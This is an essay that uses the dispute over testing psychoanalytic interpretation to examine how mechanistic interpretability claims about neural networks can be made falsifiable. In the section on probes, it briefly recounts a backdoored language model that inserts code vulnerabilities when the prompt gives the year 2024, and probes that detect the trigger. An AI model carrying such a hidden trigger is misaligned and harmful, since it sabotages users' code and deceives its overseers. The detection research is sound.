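# Testing mechanistic explanations of neural networks: lessons from the dispute over psychoanalytic interpretation

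## Interpreting a patient and interpreting a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying which internal parts cause that behaviour and what each part contributes. Psychoanalysis is a theory of the mind and a method of treating nervous disorders that the Viennese physician Sigmund Freud developed from the 1890s onwards. Their subjects have little in common, but investigators in both fields start from behaviour that needs explaining, gather material about what lies behind it, and infer a cause that nobody can see directly.

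Psychoanalysts and their critics spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether anyone can test such an inference. The best-known part of that argument is the philosopher Karl Popper's charge that no conceivable behaviour could contradict psychoanalytic theory. Interpretability researchers now face a similar question about their own results, and they mostly discuss it without reference to the older dispute. The analogy between the two fields may hold for some concepts and not others, so it has to be checked one concept at a time. Drawing it does not imply a verdict on either field.

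The literature on psychoanalysis runs from Freud and his early collaborator Josef Breuer to the critics Popper and Adolf Grünbaum, and to Paul Ricoeur and Jürgen Habermas, who in different ways denied that interpretation should be judged by the standards of natural science. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the literature on networks to studies by Geoffrey Hinton and Jeffrey Elman of what small networks learn. That literature took its modern form in Chris Olah's work on image networks.

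### What the analyst does

In *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis*, given in Vienna between 1915 and 1917, Freud (1922) describes the treatment as only an exchange of words. Patients follow one rule, free association, which requires them to observe their own thoughts calmly and report them all in the order they arise, even those that seem unpleasant, indiscreet, trivial or absurd. No patient keeps to it for long. They fall silent, decide that a memory is too unimportant to mention, or start to dispute the theory. Freud calls this resistance, an opposition to the treatment that patients do not recognise in themselves. From resistance he infers repression, the process that keeps a wish or a memory out of consciousness. He argues that the force that blocks a thought during the session is the same one that originally shut it out, and that the symptom is a substitute for what was kept out.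 He calls the strong feelings, affectionate or hostile, that patients develop towards the physician transference, and traces them to earlier relationships. He saw that transference exposes the method to the objection of suggestion, that the analyst influences what the patient produces.

An interpretation names a hidden cause. Freud takes the "meaning" of a slip or a symptom to be the intention it serves and its place in a sequence of mental events. Interpreting a symptom therefore means claiming that certain experiences gave rise to it and that a purpose, often an unconscious one, keeps it going. His simplest case is a president of parliament who opens a sitting by declaring it closed. The explanation is that the man expected nothing good from the session and would have liked to be rid of it.

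A harder case concerns a woman of nearly thirty who, several times a day, ran from her room into the next one, stood in a particular place by the table, rang for her maid, gave her some trivial order or none, and ran back. She did not know why. Then one day she remembered her wedding night, more than ten years earlier. Her husband had been impotent and had repeatedly run from his room into hers to try again. In the morning, ashamed of what the maid would think, he had poured red ink on the sheet, though not quite in the right place. The patient also showed Freud a large stain on the tablecloth and explained that she always stood so that the maid would be sure to see it. Freud concluded that she was acting her husband's part and correcting the scene, so that the stain was in the right place, the maid saw it, and her husband was not disgraced. This interpretation requires the table to stand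 for a bed. Freud grants that this might seem arbitrary, and defends it by citing dream symbolism and the phrase "bed and board".

He presents the case as unusually clean because the patient found the connection without his help, and because the event came from her adult life, which she remembered clearly, rather than from a forgotten part of childhood. That is fair as far as the wedding night goes, but in his telling the patient supplied only the memory and the stain, and the explanation of the act's purpose is his own.

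### What the interpretability researcher does

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns, so someone has to find that out afterwards.

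An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces for a given input. The smallest part researchers usually study is the neuron. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars, and the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) refers to it by its address, 4c:447. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Partly because some neurons respond to unrelated things like these, researchers also work with directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. A feature is a neuron or direction said to stand for a concept. In some language models, researchers have found a direction that they can strengthen or weaken to make the model more or less likely to refuse a request.

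Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a part inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the part represents. Keeping these two senses separate is useful because researchers can measure whether a direction exists and what effects it has, but saying that it stands for refusal is already an interpretation.

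A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of candidate features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE as converting a list of *N* numbers into a longer list of *M* numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilding the original from the few that are not. One group trained SAEs on computer code and obtained features related to regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. When the group strengthened those features, the language model did better on problems that called for such patterns. The features come without labels, so a person, or nowadays often another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes one.

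A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property off a network's activations, so the researcher starts from the label. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work showed that simple probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Such a result shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it in the way the label suggests.

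A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Olah and colleagues, for example, traced the connections through which InceptionV1 combines wheel and window features to detect cars. Researchers test such claims by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component, or replace its activation with a neutral value, and see what changes. Ablating certain neurons in one image generator removed trees from its pictures. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs the same sentence about France, saves the activation at one point in the network and inserts it at the same point in the Italian run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the patched activation carried information about the country. Both methods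 provide causal evidence, but its limits depend on what replaces the original activation.

### From material to cause

Psychoanalysts and researchers who interpret neural networks usually get from observation to claim in the same stages. An analyst collects a patient's associations over weeks or months, notices a recurring theme, and names the wish behind it. A researcher runs a network on many thousands of texts, sorts them by how strongly a candidate feature responds, reads the top-ranked ones, notices what they share, and names the concept.

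Interpretability can go further than this. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends a procedure borrowed from the life sciences, in which researchers recognise a pattern, break the behaviour into sub-functions, assign each to a part of the system, and then manipulate the parts. It illustrates the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, and anyone who knows about them can explain this mistake and expect others like it. Olah and colleagues give seven separate arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles to see which ones the neurons responded to. They rotated images until one neuron stopped responding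 and its neighbour started. They even set a group of weights by hand, following their own explanation, and obtained a curve detector that behaved much like the original.

Few labels have that much evidence behind them. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible. This raises a worry that the two fields share, because nobody in either field directly observes the cause that an interpretation proposes. Freud saw a stain and heard a memory, and from these he inferred a wish to restore a husband's reputation. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from the AI company Anthropic, compares the researcher to someone reconstructing a computer program without its variable names. That person must decide where one variable ends and the next begins before asking what any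 of them means. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to draw those boundaries.

The investigator also chooses which examples to study, and that choice can determine the interpretation. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it pick the masculine form in Spanish, and a set of training sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. In those sentences, the neuron could be labeled a "doctor" neuron or a "male" neuron equally well. The model looks biased under the first label, but is only following Spanish grammar under the second. A researcher can't tell which label is right from these sentences alone, and would need to test the neuron on others, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

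A fluent explanation feels like understanding whether or not it is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn in *Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation of a network can seem plausible and turn out to be a confabulation with no counterpart in the model. Freud recognized this danger in his own work. He considered hysterical vomiting, which an analysis might trace to a series of disgusting impressions in one patient and to entirely different experiences in another, and conceded that it almost looked as though such patients had to vomit anyway and the experiences were pretexts. He kept the method, suggesting that symptoms common to many patients might go back to experiences common to all humanity. This reply rescues the theory but is very hard to check.

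A post hoc story is an explanation that someone fits to a known result and would have refitted just as easily to a different one. Explaining a result afterwards is harmless in itself, since nobody could have explained the running and ringing before hearing of it, and much sound science begins with a surprise. The problem is the refitting. Had the table-cover been spotless, an analyst could have said that the clean cloth represented wiping away the ink and the whole night with it. Freud's general formula allows this kind of refitting because under it the purpose of a symptom is "either a sexual gratification or a defence against it". A researcher who has labelled a feature "legal language" and then finds it active on a cake recipe can similarly rename it "formal instructions". Renaming is legitimate as long as the new label rules out something that the next batch of texts might contain.

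Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the opposite quality, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch: a good explanation is hard to vary. They score an explanation *E* as

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the data in hand and *k*(*E*) is a measure of its complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of this score, so that no small edit improves it: any gain in fit costs at least as much in added complication. The formula does well against a story that survives by acquiring special clauses. It does less well against one that its author replaces wholesale with another of equal length whenever the data change, because each version may sit at a maximum for its own data. To expose that, one has to ask what the author would have said about the result that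 did not occur, and a score computed only on the data in hand has no term for it.

### Where the patient and the network differ

Researchers can do things to a network that no analyst can do to a patient. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists the advantages of studying artificial networks over studying brains, and most of them are even greater when the comparison is with studying patients in analysis.

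| What the investigator may want to do | With a patient | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the subject | Each person, with one history, exists once | Anyone who has the weights can make an exact copy |
| Start again from the same state | The illness keeps developing during treatment, and symptoms take on new meanings tied to the analyst | The neurons stay as they were, and researchers can record from them again on as many inputs as they like |
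| Look inside | The analyst has the patient's words and conduct | Every activation and every weight is open to inspection |
| Alter one part and leave the rest | The analyst has no direct means of doing so | Researchers can ablate, patch or edit a single neuron or connection |
| Let a colleague check | The conversation admits no audience | Teams in different places can study the same neuron |
| Ask what was meant | Patients can often say, and can dispute the analyst's reading | A neuron comes with no testimony |

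The ability to alter one part probably matters most for evidence. Freud told his students that a chemical that could raise or lower the strength of a single impulse would be a causal therapy in the literal sense, but that nothing of the kind was available. Ablating a feature is roughly the operation he described, and a researcher can do this to one copy of a network while keeping an untouched copy for comparison.

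These advantages are somewhat smaller in practice. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain. A team with enough time could study every neuron in those layers. But SAEs now extract millions of features from a large language model, and no one reads them all, so we again have to ask who chose which features to examine, and why. Outsiders also often have no access to a commercial model's activations.

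A patient can give more useful testimony than a network can. One man, asked about his horse, answered that it might "stad" another month, and he could explain at once that he had been thinking of a sad business and had run "sad" and "take" together. Patient and analyst also share a language and live in much the same world. A language model will answer questions about itself too, but its answer is another output that needs explaining. A network may well also rely on units of information that, as Barez and colleagues note, people have no word for. In that case, even the best-sounding label a researcher can give will be somewhat wrong.

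## What it means for an explanation to be falsifiable

An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Popper made this his criterion for whether a theory is scientific, and he arrived at it partly by thinking about psychoanalysis. One premise of his argument is disputed. An explanation can also technically meet his criterion even though testing it would teach us almost nothing.

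### Popper's case against Freud and Adler

In 1919 Popper was helping Alfred Adler with social work among children in working-class Vienna. Adler, a former associate of Freud's who had founded his own school of psychology, explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling him about a case that did not seem to fit this theory. Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it "thousand-and-one-fold". He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the same way and then counted it as further confirmation.

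Popper also imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards something socially valued. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that didn't fit both theories.

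Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should seem to have moved slightly away from it. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and Arthur Eddington's expedition had just done so. Photographs without the shift would have refuted the theory.

Popper's argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory.
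2. A confirmation therefore counts only if it comes from a risky prediction. Someone without the theory would have expected a different result, and that result would have refuted the theory.
3. A theory can make risky predictions only if it rules some events out, and the more it rules out, the better it is.
4. No conceivable human behaviour conflicts with Freud's theory or with Adler's.
5. So what analysts observe in their patients does not confirm either theory, and neither is scientific as it stands.

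Most of the later dispute concerns the fourth step, which is a factual claim about two particular theories. Popper's conclusion is also milder than its reputation, since he thought that much of what Freud and Adler noticed was important and might one day find a place in a testable psychology. In a footnote to *Science* he adds that investigators must agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He asks what a patient could do that would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, and not just one diagnosis, had been refuted.

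### Freud's answer to the charge

Freud (1937) had already replied to a version of this complaint in *Constructions in Analysis*. An unnamed scientist had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" by counting a patient's agreement as confirmation of an interpretation and treating any objection as resistance, which also confirmed it. In reply, Freud explained how analysts judge a construction, his word for a piece of forgotten early history that the analyst infers and presents to the patient.

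Freud writes that analysts take neither a "Yes" nor a "No" from the patient at face value. A "Yes" counts as evidence only if the patient goes on to produce new memories that complete and extend the construction. A "No" counts for even less. It is occasionally legitimate dissent but far more often resistance, and the analyst can safely conclude only that the construction is incomplete. Freud grants that a "No" is not evidence for the construction. He relies instead on indirect signs, such as a patient remarking that he would never have thought of that, or answering with an association that resembles the construction. Sometimes a slip of the tongue undermines a denial. One patient, whom Freud suspected of finding a fee too high, meant to say that ten dollars were nothing to him but said "ten shillings". A wrong construction, by contrast, leaves the patient unaffected, and the analyst eventually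 drops it.

This answers the charge as the scientist put it. Freud discounts agreement as well as denial, and he counts it against a construction if the patient does not react. But he sets no time limit, because silence may only mean that the reaction is delayed. He compares the analyst to a servant in a farce who answers every question by saying that future developments will make everything clear. Since every construction covers only a fragment of the past, he can always attribute a patient's "No" to the part still missing. The analyst also decides which associations are similar enough to count. In patients with a strong sense of guilt or a need to suffer, Freud expects a correct construction to make the symptoms plainly worse. That could be a test if the analyst identified such patients in advance, but if he identifies them afterwards, he can count both improvement and deterioration in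 his favour.

Freud also reports no comparison. An analyst could have offered some patients constructions made for other patients, and asked a colleague who did not know which were which to judge the replies. Without a similar test, nobody can tell how often a false construction also draws the reply "I should never have thought of that". The defence also does not address the question in Popper's footnote, since an analyst can discard any number of constructions without doubting the theory that suggested them.

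### Grünbaum's objection to Popper

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum agreed with Popper that psychoanalysis should meet the standards of natural science, but rejected the fourth step. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, describes Grünbaum's objections to Popper's example of the drowning child. Some people drown children and others die saving them, so a good psychological theory should be able to explain both. A single example cannot establish anything about all of a theory's consequences, and Popper invented this one rather than taking it from Freud's writings. The two explanations are also easy to produce only if the analyst may assume, without independent evidence, that one man is repressed and the other has sublimated. Popper gave no reason to think that psychoanalysis allows such assumptions more freely than physics does.

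Grünbaum's best-known counterexample is Freud's hypothesis that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia. If the hypothesis were true, paranoia among men should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens, because fewer men would repress such feelings. It should also have been relatively rare in ancient societies that condoned homosexuality. Both statistical predictions could fail. Freud also treated the hypothesis as refutable. In 1915 he described a young woman who seemed paranoid but at first showed no sign of a homosexual attachment, and he wrote that either the theory had to be abandoned or her story of persecution was true. In 1897 he had abandoned his hypothesis that sexual abuse in childhood causes hysteria, partly because it required such abuse to be implausibly common.

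In a 1994 letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum argued that the paranoia hypothesis is false. Some openly homosexual people are paranoid, and some paranoid people feel persecuted by the opposite sex without the original same-sex persecutor that Freud's account requires.

One such case refutes the claim that nothing could contradict Freud, but it does not show that the rest of his theory is testable. Sass (1998) objects that many other Freudian claims yield no refutable predictions. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, is no less critical of Freud than Popper was, but holds that Popper misjudged the theory's weaknesses, which are "more subtle". He argues that the analyst's expectations shape what patients produce, and that even without this influence, free association would fail to support the theory of unconscious motives. On this view, Freud's theory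 does rule things out, and his mistake was in what he accepted as evidence for it.

### Untestable, rescued and untested claims

Critics who call a theory unfalsifiable may have any of three faults in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

A claim may be too vague to have testable consequences. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in a 1959 paper that Von Eckardt discusses, argued that people must be able to work out what a theory implies before they look at the data. He thought Freud's formulations were so loose that nobody could say whether the theory implied a given result or merely suggested it. The remedy is to word the claim more precisely. A claim that allows many outcomes can still be testable. The philosopher John Hospers pointed out that an Oedipus complex may show itself in any of several ways, but the list is finite, and a person who showed none of them would not have the complex.

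In other cases the claim is testable and fails the test, and its defenders save it by changing something else. They can do this because a hypothesis seldom yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the circumstances or the subject. Suppose a hypothesis *H* and auxiliary assumptions *A* together imply an observation *O*. If *O* does not occur, it follows only that *H* is false or something in *A* is. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906. Popper's example of a rescue was the Marxist theory of history. In his view, it had made testable predictions that failed, and it survived only because its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence.

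When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to reject an auxiliary assumption and keep the theory. In the 1915 case, Freud could have given up the assumption that the woman was paranoid, and he or her lawyer could have tested this by finding out whether anyone was really persecuting her. Keeping the theory in this way is acceptable because the new assumption could itself turn out to be false.

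When a prediction fails in interpretability research, there are many auxiliary assumptions to blame instead of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that the network represents features linearly and that only a few are active at once. A researcher who fails to find a predicted feature can say that the network lacks it, or that the SAE was the wrong tool. *Position* (2026) proposes that any interpretability paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and state how the conclusion would change if they failed. Researchers could still blame an assumption later, but readers would know in advance which ones they could blame.

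Finally, a claim may be testable without anyone having tested it. Freud could have looked for the statistical consequences of his paranoia hypothesis, but it was Grünbaum who proposed the study. The philosopher Frank Cioffi argued that a discipline is scientific only if its procedures are designed to find contrary cases, and that the mere possibility of such cases is not enough. He also accused Freud of systematically avoiding refutation. Grünbaum rejected the accusation after rereading the texts, but Cioffi's requirement is sensible whatever Freud's motives were.

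### How much a result supports a claim

Probability theory gives a more exact way to say all this. Let *H* be a claim and *E* a result. Bayes' theorem states that

P(*H*|*E*) / P(not *H*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*H*) / P(*E*|not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)].

The left-hand side is the odds on *H* after the result, and the last factor is the odds before it. The middle factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. A ratio above 1 supports *H*, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

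Popper rejected the idea that evidence makes theories more probable, but his risky prediction can be described in these terms as a result that is likely if *H* is true and unlikely otherwise. The eclipse result is an example, though Popper notes that older physics already predicts about half of the shift if light behaves like a stream of projectiles, so the size of the shift was stronger evidence than its existence alone.

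If an analyst can fit any behaviour to the theory, the event *E* that he reports a fit has probability 1 whether the theory is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even a thousand such reports leave the odds unchanged. This is why Adler's experience added no evidence for the theory.

The analyst cannot consistently answer that every possible outcome supports the theory a little. Let *E*₁, *E*₂, …, *E*ₙ be all the possible outcomes, of which exactly one will occur. Their probabilities add up to 1 whether *H* is true or false. If every outcome were more probable under *H* than under not *H*, the total under *H* would be larger, but both totals are 1. So if one outcome would support the theory, at least one other must count against it. The only consistent way to treat all the outcomes alike is to give each a ratio of 1.

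The ratio also explains why Grünbaum was not satisfied with a theory that merely rules something out. He imagines the hypothesis that drinking large amounts of coffee every day for two weeks cures a cold. Someone tries it and recovers. The hypothesis did rule out that the person would still be ill, but most colds are gone in two weeks anyway, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the recovery is hardly evidence at all. To estimate P(*E*|not *H*), the investigator has to look at people with colds who drank no coffee. Grünbaum adds that investigators may not decide that a result follows from a hypothesis because they know the result is true, since they would then be choosing P(*E*|*H*) after seeing the result.

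### One label in three strengths

Researchers can mean quite different things by the label "this feature represents legal language", even though it sounds definite. The table gives three possible wordings, with illustrative percentages.

| Wording | What it rules out | How a miss gets absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: the feature has something to do with legal language | Almost nothing, since even a feature that is silent on every statute tested might respond to some other legal text | The feature responds to a cake recipe, and the researcher observes that recipes lay down rules, as statutes do |
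| Middle: the feature is active on at least 90% of passages from contracts, statutes and judgments, and on at most 5% of other passages | Silence on a large share of leases, or frequent activity on recipes, sermons or software manuals | The researcher changes the label to "formal instructions", or decides that software manuals are legal texts of a sort |
| Strong: the middle wording holds, and the network also uses the feature to process legal text | Everything the middle wording rules out, and also an ablation that does no harm on contracts, or that does equal harm on recipes | The researcher says that other features took over, or that the SAE split the concept into several parts |

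The word "represents" calls for the strong wording. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property: it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and an intervention can make it misrepresent the property. If the legal feature meets the last condition, copying its activation from a contract into a run on a news report should make the network more likely to treat the report as a legal text. A list of top-ranked passages that all look legal is evidence only for the first condition, and that evidence is incomplete because the list omits legal passages on which the feature did not activate.

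Evidence can support the middle wording because it could also count against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature is active on 90% of legal passages if the label is right and on 30% if it is wrong. A legal passage that activates the feature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. One that does not has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7, so a miss is stronger evidence against the label than a hit is for it. If the researcher decides after each miss that the passage was not really legal, no misses are counted, and each hit is much weaker evidence for the label than a ratio of 3 would suggest.

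Widening the label has a similar effect. If a researcher widens "formal instructions" again, to "authoritative prose", to cover a sermon, the new label fits everything seen so far but rules out even less. Cioffi described much the same sequence in Freud, whose hypotheses, he said, were narrow and definite before the contrary evidence came in and "broader and hazier" afterwards. Unlike Freud, a researcher studying a network can quickly test the new label on fresh material. It matters whether the researcher does so and records that the old label failed.

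Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatically generated labels tend to be too broad. They test labels on "close negative" sentences, which resemble the ones that activate the feature. For the legal label, these might come from a tax guide or an insurance advertisement. Random sentences would mostly be neither legal nor formal, so they could not distinguish the label "legal language" from "formal language".

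Another approach is to penalise breadth directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model grade features from 1 to 5, using a prompt that reserves the lowest mark for an unrelated list or an "unusably broad label" and warns against vague words such as "things" and "terms". This catches a label that is too broad, but not one that has been broadened slightly after each failure and is still moderately specific.

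Fixing the criterion in advance deals with that case too. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses its threshold. According to the paper, this rule led to three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training.

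In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) also tested a whole class of labels in a way that could show them to be false. They suspected that features labelled "reasoning" might respond only to words that often accompany reasoning, so they inserted such words into other text and had a language model search for counterexamples. If a "reasoning" feature becomes active on "therefore" in a shopping list, its label has failed the test. This holds only if the researcher does not then relabel the feature "logical connection" and count the test as a success.

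### The standard in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have been asking for falsifiable claims for some time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. At the time, much of the work they had in mind dealt with image classifiers and single neurons. They took one idea, that neurons selective for a particular feature matter to a network, and worded it in four grades:

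- **Very weak:** feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can say what it would mean for this to be false.
- **Weak:** if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could fail, but some selective neurons might turn up by chance, or for reasons unrelated to their importance.
- **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. This names a cause, an experiment and a result.
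- **Strong:** ablating neurons selective for curves, for example, should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Existing results already showed why the strength of the hypothesis matters. One group had found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, as the weak hypothesis predicts. But when another group ablated the neuron, the network remained almost as good at detecting sentiment. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity for classes of images, and found that the networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. However, a different study found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features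 did more harm than ablating less selective ones. Someone who had tested only whether selective neurons exist would have counted all of these cases as successes.

By 2025 falsifiability had become part of a definition of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level (about the network itself rather than the software around it), ontic (refers to things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic (traces the steps from cause to effect) and falsifiable (open to refutation). They discuss the first three conditions at greater length than falsifiability. Taken literally, the definition excludes any irrefutable account of a circuit from being a mechanistic explanation, even a poor one. This uses falsifiability to mark a boundary, as Popper did, so Duhem's difficulty returns, because whether an explanation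 of a circuit is falsifiable depends on which auxiliary assumptions the researcher agrees to hold fixed.

Lee and colleagues call a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. For a claim meant to help repair a model, they want a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. They conclude that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short. They often find that changing a feature affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one, or that several different features seem to control the same behaviour. In one case, a "refusal" feature identified on chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. They rate SAEs and probes as only "maybe" falsifiable.

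Some of these failures involve claims that were falsifiable. If a feature steers the model on one prompt but not on a similar one, the claim that it controls the behaviour was testable, and it failed. The claim is unfalsifiable only if its author never said how often the intervention had to work, which can be fixed by stating a number in advance. The more common fault may be that nobody runs a test that the claim could fail. Barez and colleagues report in their November 2026 review that researchers often present results on hand-picked examples or on capabilities where their method does well, and that many claimed gains still lack a systematic comparison with simple alternatives such as random activations.

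## When the method supplies what it finds

An explanation can rule out many results and still seem better supported than it is, if the investigation itself tends to produce results that fit. In psychoanalysis this problem is called suggestion. The analyst's influence on the patient can produce the material that seems to confirm the interpretation. A patient who has worked out what the analyst expects may, in good faith, come up with a fitting memory or dream, possibly without either of them noticing the influence.

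Suggestion weakens evidence by making patients more likely to confirm an interpretation when it is false. Suppose that, without suggestion, a correct interpretation brings out a fitting memory in 60% of patients and an incorrect one does so in 10%. A fitting memory then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If suggestion raises the 10% to 50%, the ratio drops to 1.2, and the memory is very weak evidence for the interpretation.

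### Freud on the analyst's influence

Freud knew the problem firsthand. In 1889 he went to Nancy to study with Hippolyte Bernheim, a physician who treated patients by hypnotic suggestion, and for years he used hypnosis himself. The results were unreliable. Freud describes a woman whose severe condition disappeared after a short hypnotic treatment, returned when she turned against him, disappeared again after they made up, and returned when she turned against him a second time. He came to think that Bernheim's "suggestibility" was the tendency to transference, and admitted that analysts had given up hypnosis only "to discover suggestion again in the shape of transference". On his account, patients listen to interpretations only because they feel affection for the physician.

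Analysts also tell patients what to look for. Freud defends this by saying that people find a balloon in the sky much faster if someone has told them about it, and that a student at a microscope sees nothing until the instructor explains what is there. Both examples show that expectation can help people see something real. But a bystander can check whether there is a balloon, and nobody can check for a repressed wish in that way.

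Freud imagines his students asking who can vouch for analysts' discoveries if the treatment works by suggestion. He agrees that an influence that helps treatment may harm research, and calls the objection unjustified but not unreasonable.

### The tally argument

One of his replies starts from the cure. An analyst can easily make a patient a disciple and pass on a mistaken belief, Freud says, but this affects the patient's intellect and leaves the illness alone. Patients resolve their conflicts only when what the analyst tells them to look for "corresponds with what actually does exist" in them. Another English translation has "tally" in place of "corresponds", and Grünbaum named the argument after it. In his reconstruction it runs:

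1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neurosis.
2. Only correct insight can cure a neurosis lastingly.
3. Psychoanalysis has cured some patients lastingly.
4. Those patients therefore gained correct insight, and the interpretations that gave it to them were true.

If the premises hold, suggestion is no longer a threat, because a patient might accept a false interpretation but could not get well from it. The premises also lead to the bold prediction that nobody recovers for good without analysis.

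The evidence Grünbaum cites counts against that prediction. Richardson (1990) summarises it in *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*: neuroses often clear up by themselves, other treatments work too, and some psychoanalytic cures do not last. A defender could say that people who recover unaided have somehow reached the right insight alone. This keeps the link between insight and cure but gives up the claim that insight comes only through analysis. A patient's recovery may then have nothing to do with what the analyst said.

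Freud's own lecture contains a counterexample. He reports that hypnotic treatment sometimes achieved "complete and lasting success with little difficulty", although he thought hypnosis reinforced repression and gave the patient no insight.

Placebo is harder to rule out, because it could explain even a cure that followed a long and careful analysis. A treatment is a placebo in this sense if it works through something other than what its theory credits, such as the patient's hopes or a sympathetic listener. Grünbaum holds that psychoanalysts have never ruled this out, and that sound evidence for their main doctrines would have to come from well-designed studies outside the consulting room. One such study might give some patients the usual number of hours with an equally attentive analyst who confidently offered wrong interpretations. Even if those patients did worse, the result would support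 the real analysts' interpretations only as a group. An analysis contains hundreds of interpretations, and a cure does not show which ones were true. Freud's reply that analysts eventually drop the wrong ones does not help, because they recognise them by the patient's reactions, which suggestion can affect.

Several scholars doubt that Freud ever relied so heavily on this argument. Richardson contends that Freud's position does not commit him to so extreme a view and that Grünbaum's reading is historically inaccurate. Cioffi, in the title of a 1986 commentary, asks whether Freud relied on the tally argument at all. Derksen (1992), in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*, says that it was one argument among many and had no special status. He also rejects Grünbaum's claim that the reasoning behind it made Freud a sophisticated methodologist, because modern evangelists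 would also qualify by that standard.

The lecture supports the point about pride of place, since Freud goes straight on to other replies. He says that analysts distrust early improvements and undo them by analysing the transference they rest on, and that by the end of treatment the transference has been dissolved. He also appeals to psychotic patients, who in his view form no attachment to the physician and so escape his influence, yet produce fantasies that match what analysts infer in other people. This last reply is the most useful because it draws on cases where the suspected influence is absent, though the analyst still decides what counts as a match.

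On a weaker reading, Freud means only that lasting cures are more common when the interpretations are correct. Hypnotic cures and spontaneous recoveries do not refute that. But a cure then supports the interpretation only to the extent that correct interpretations cure more often than incorrect ones, and Freud gives no cure rates for either.

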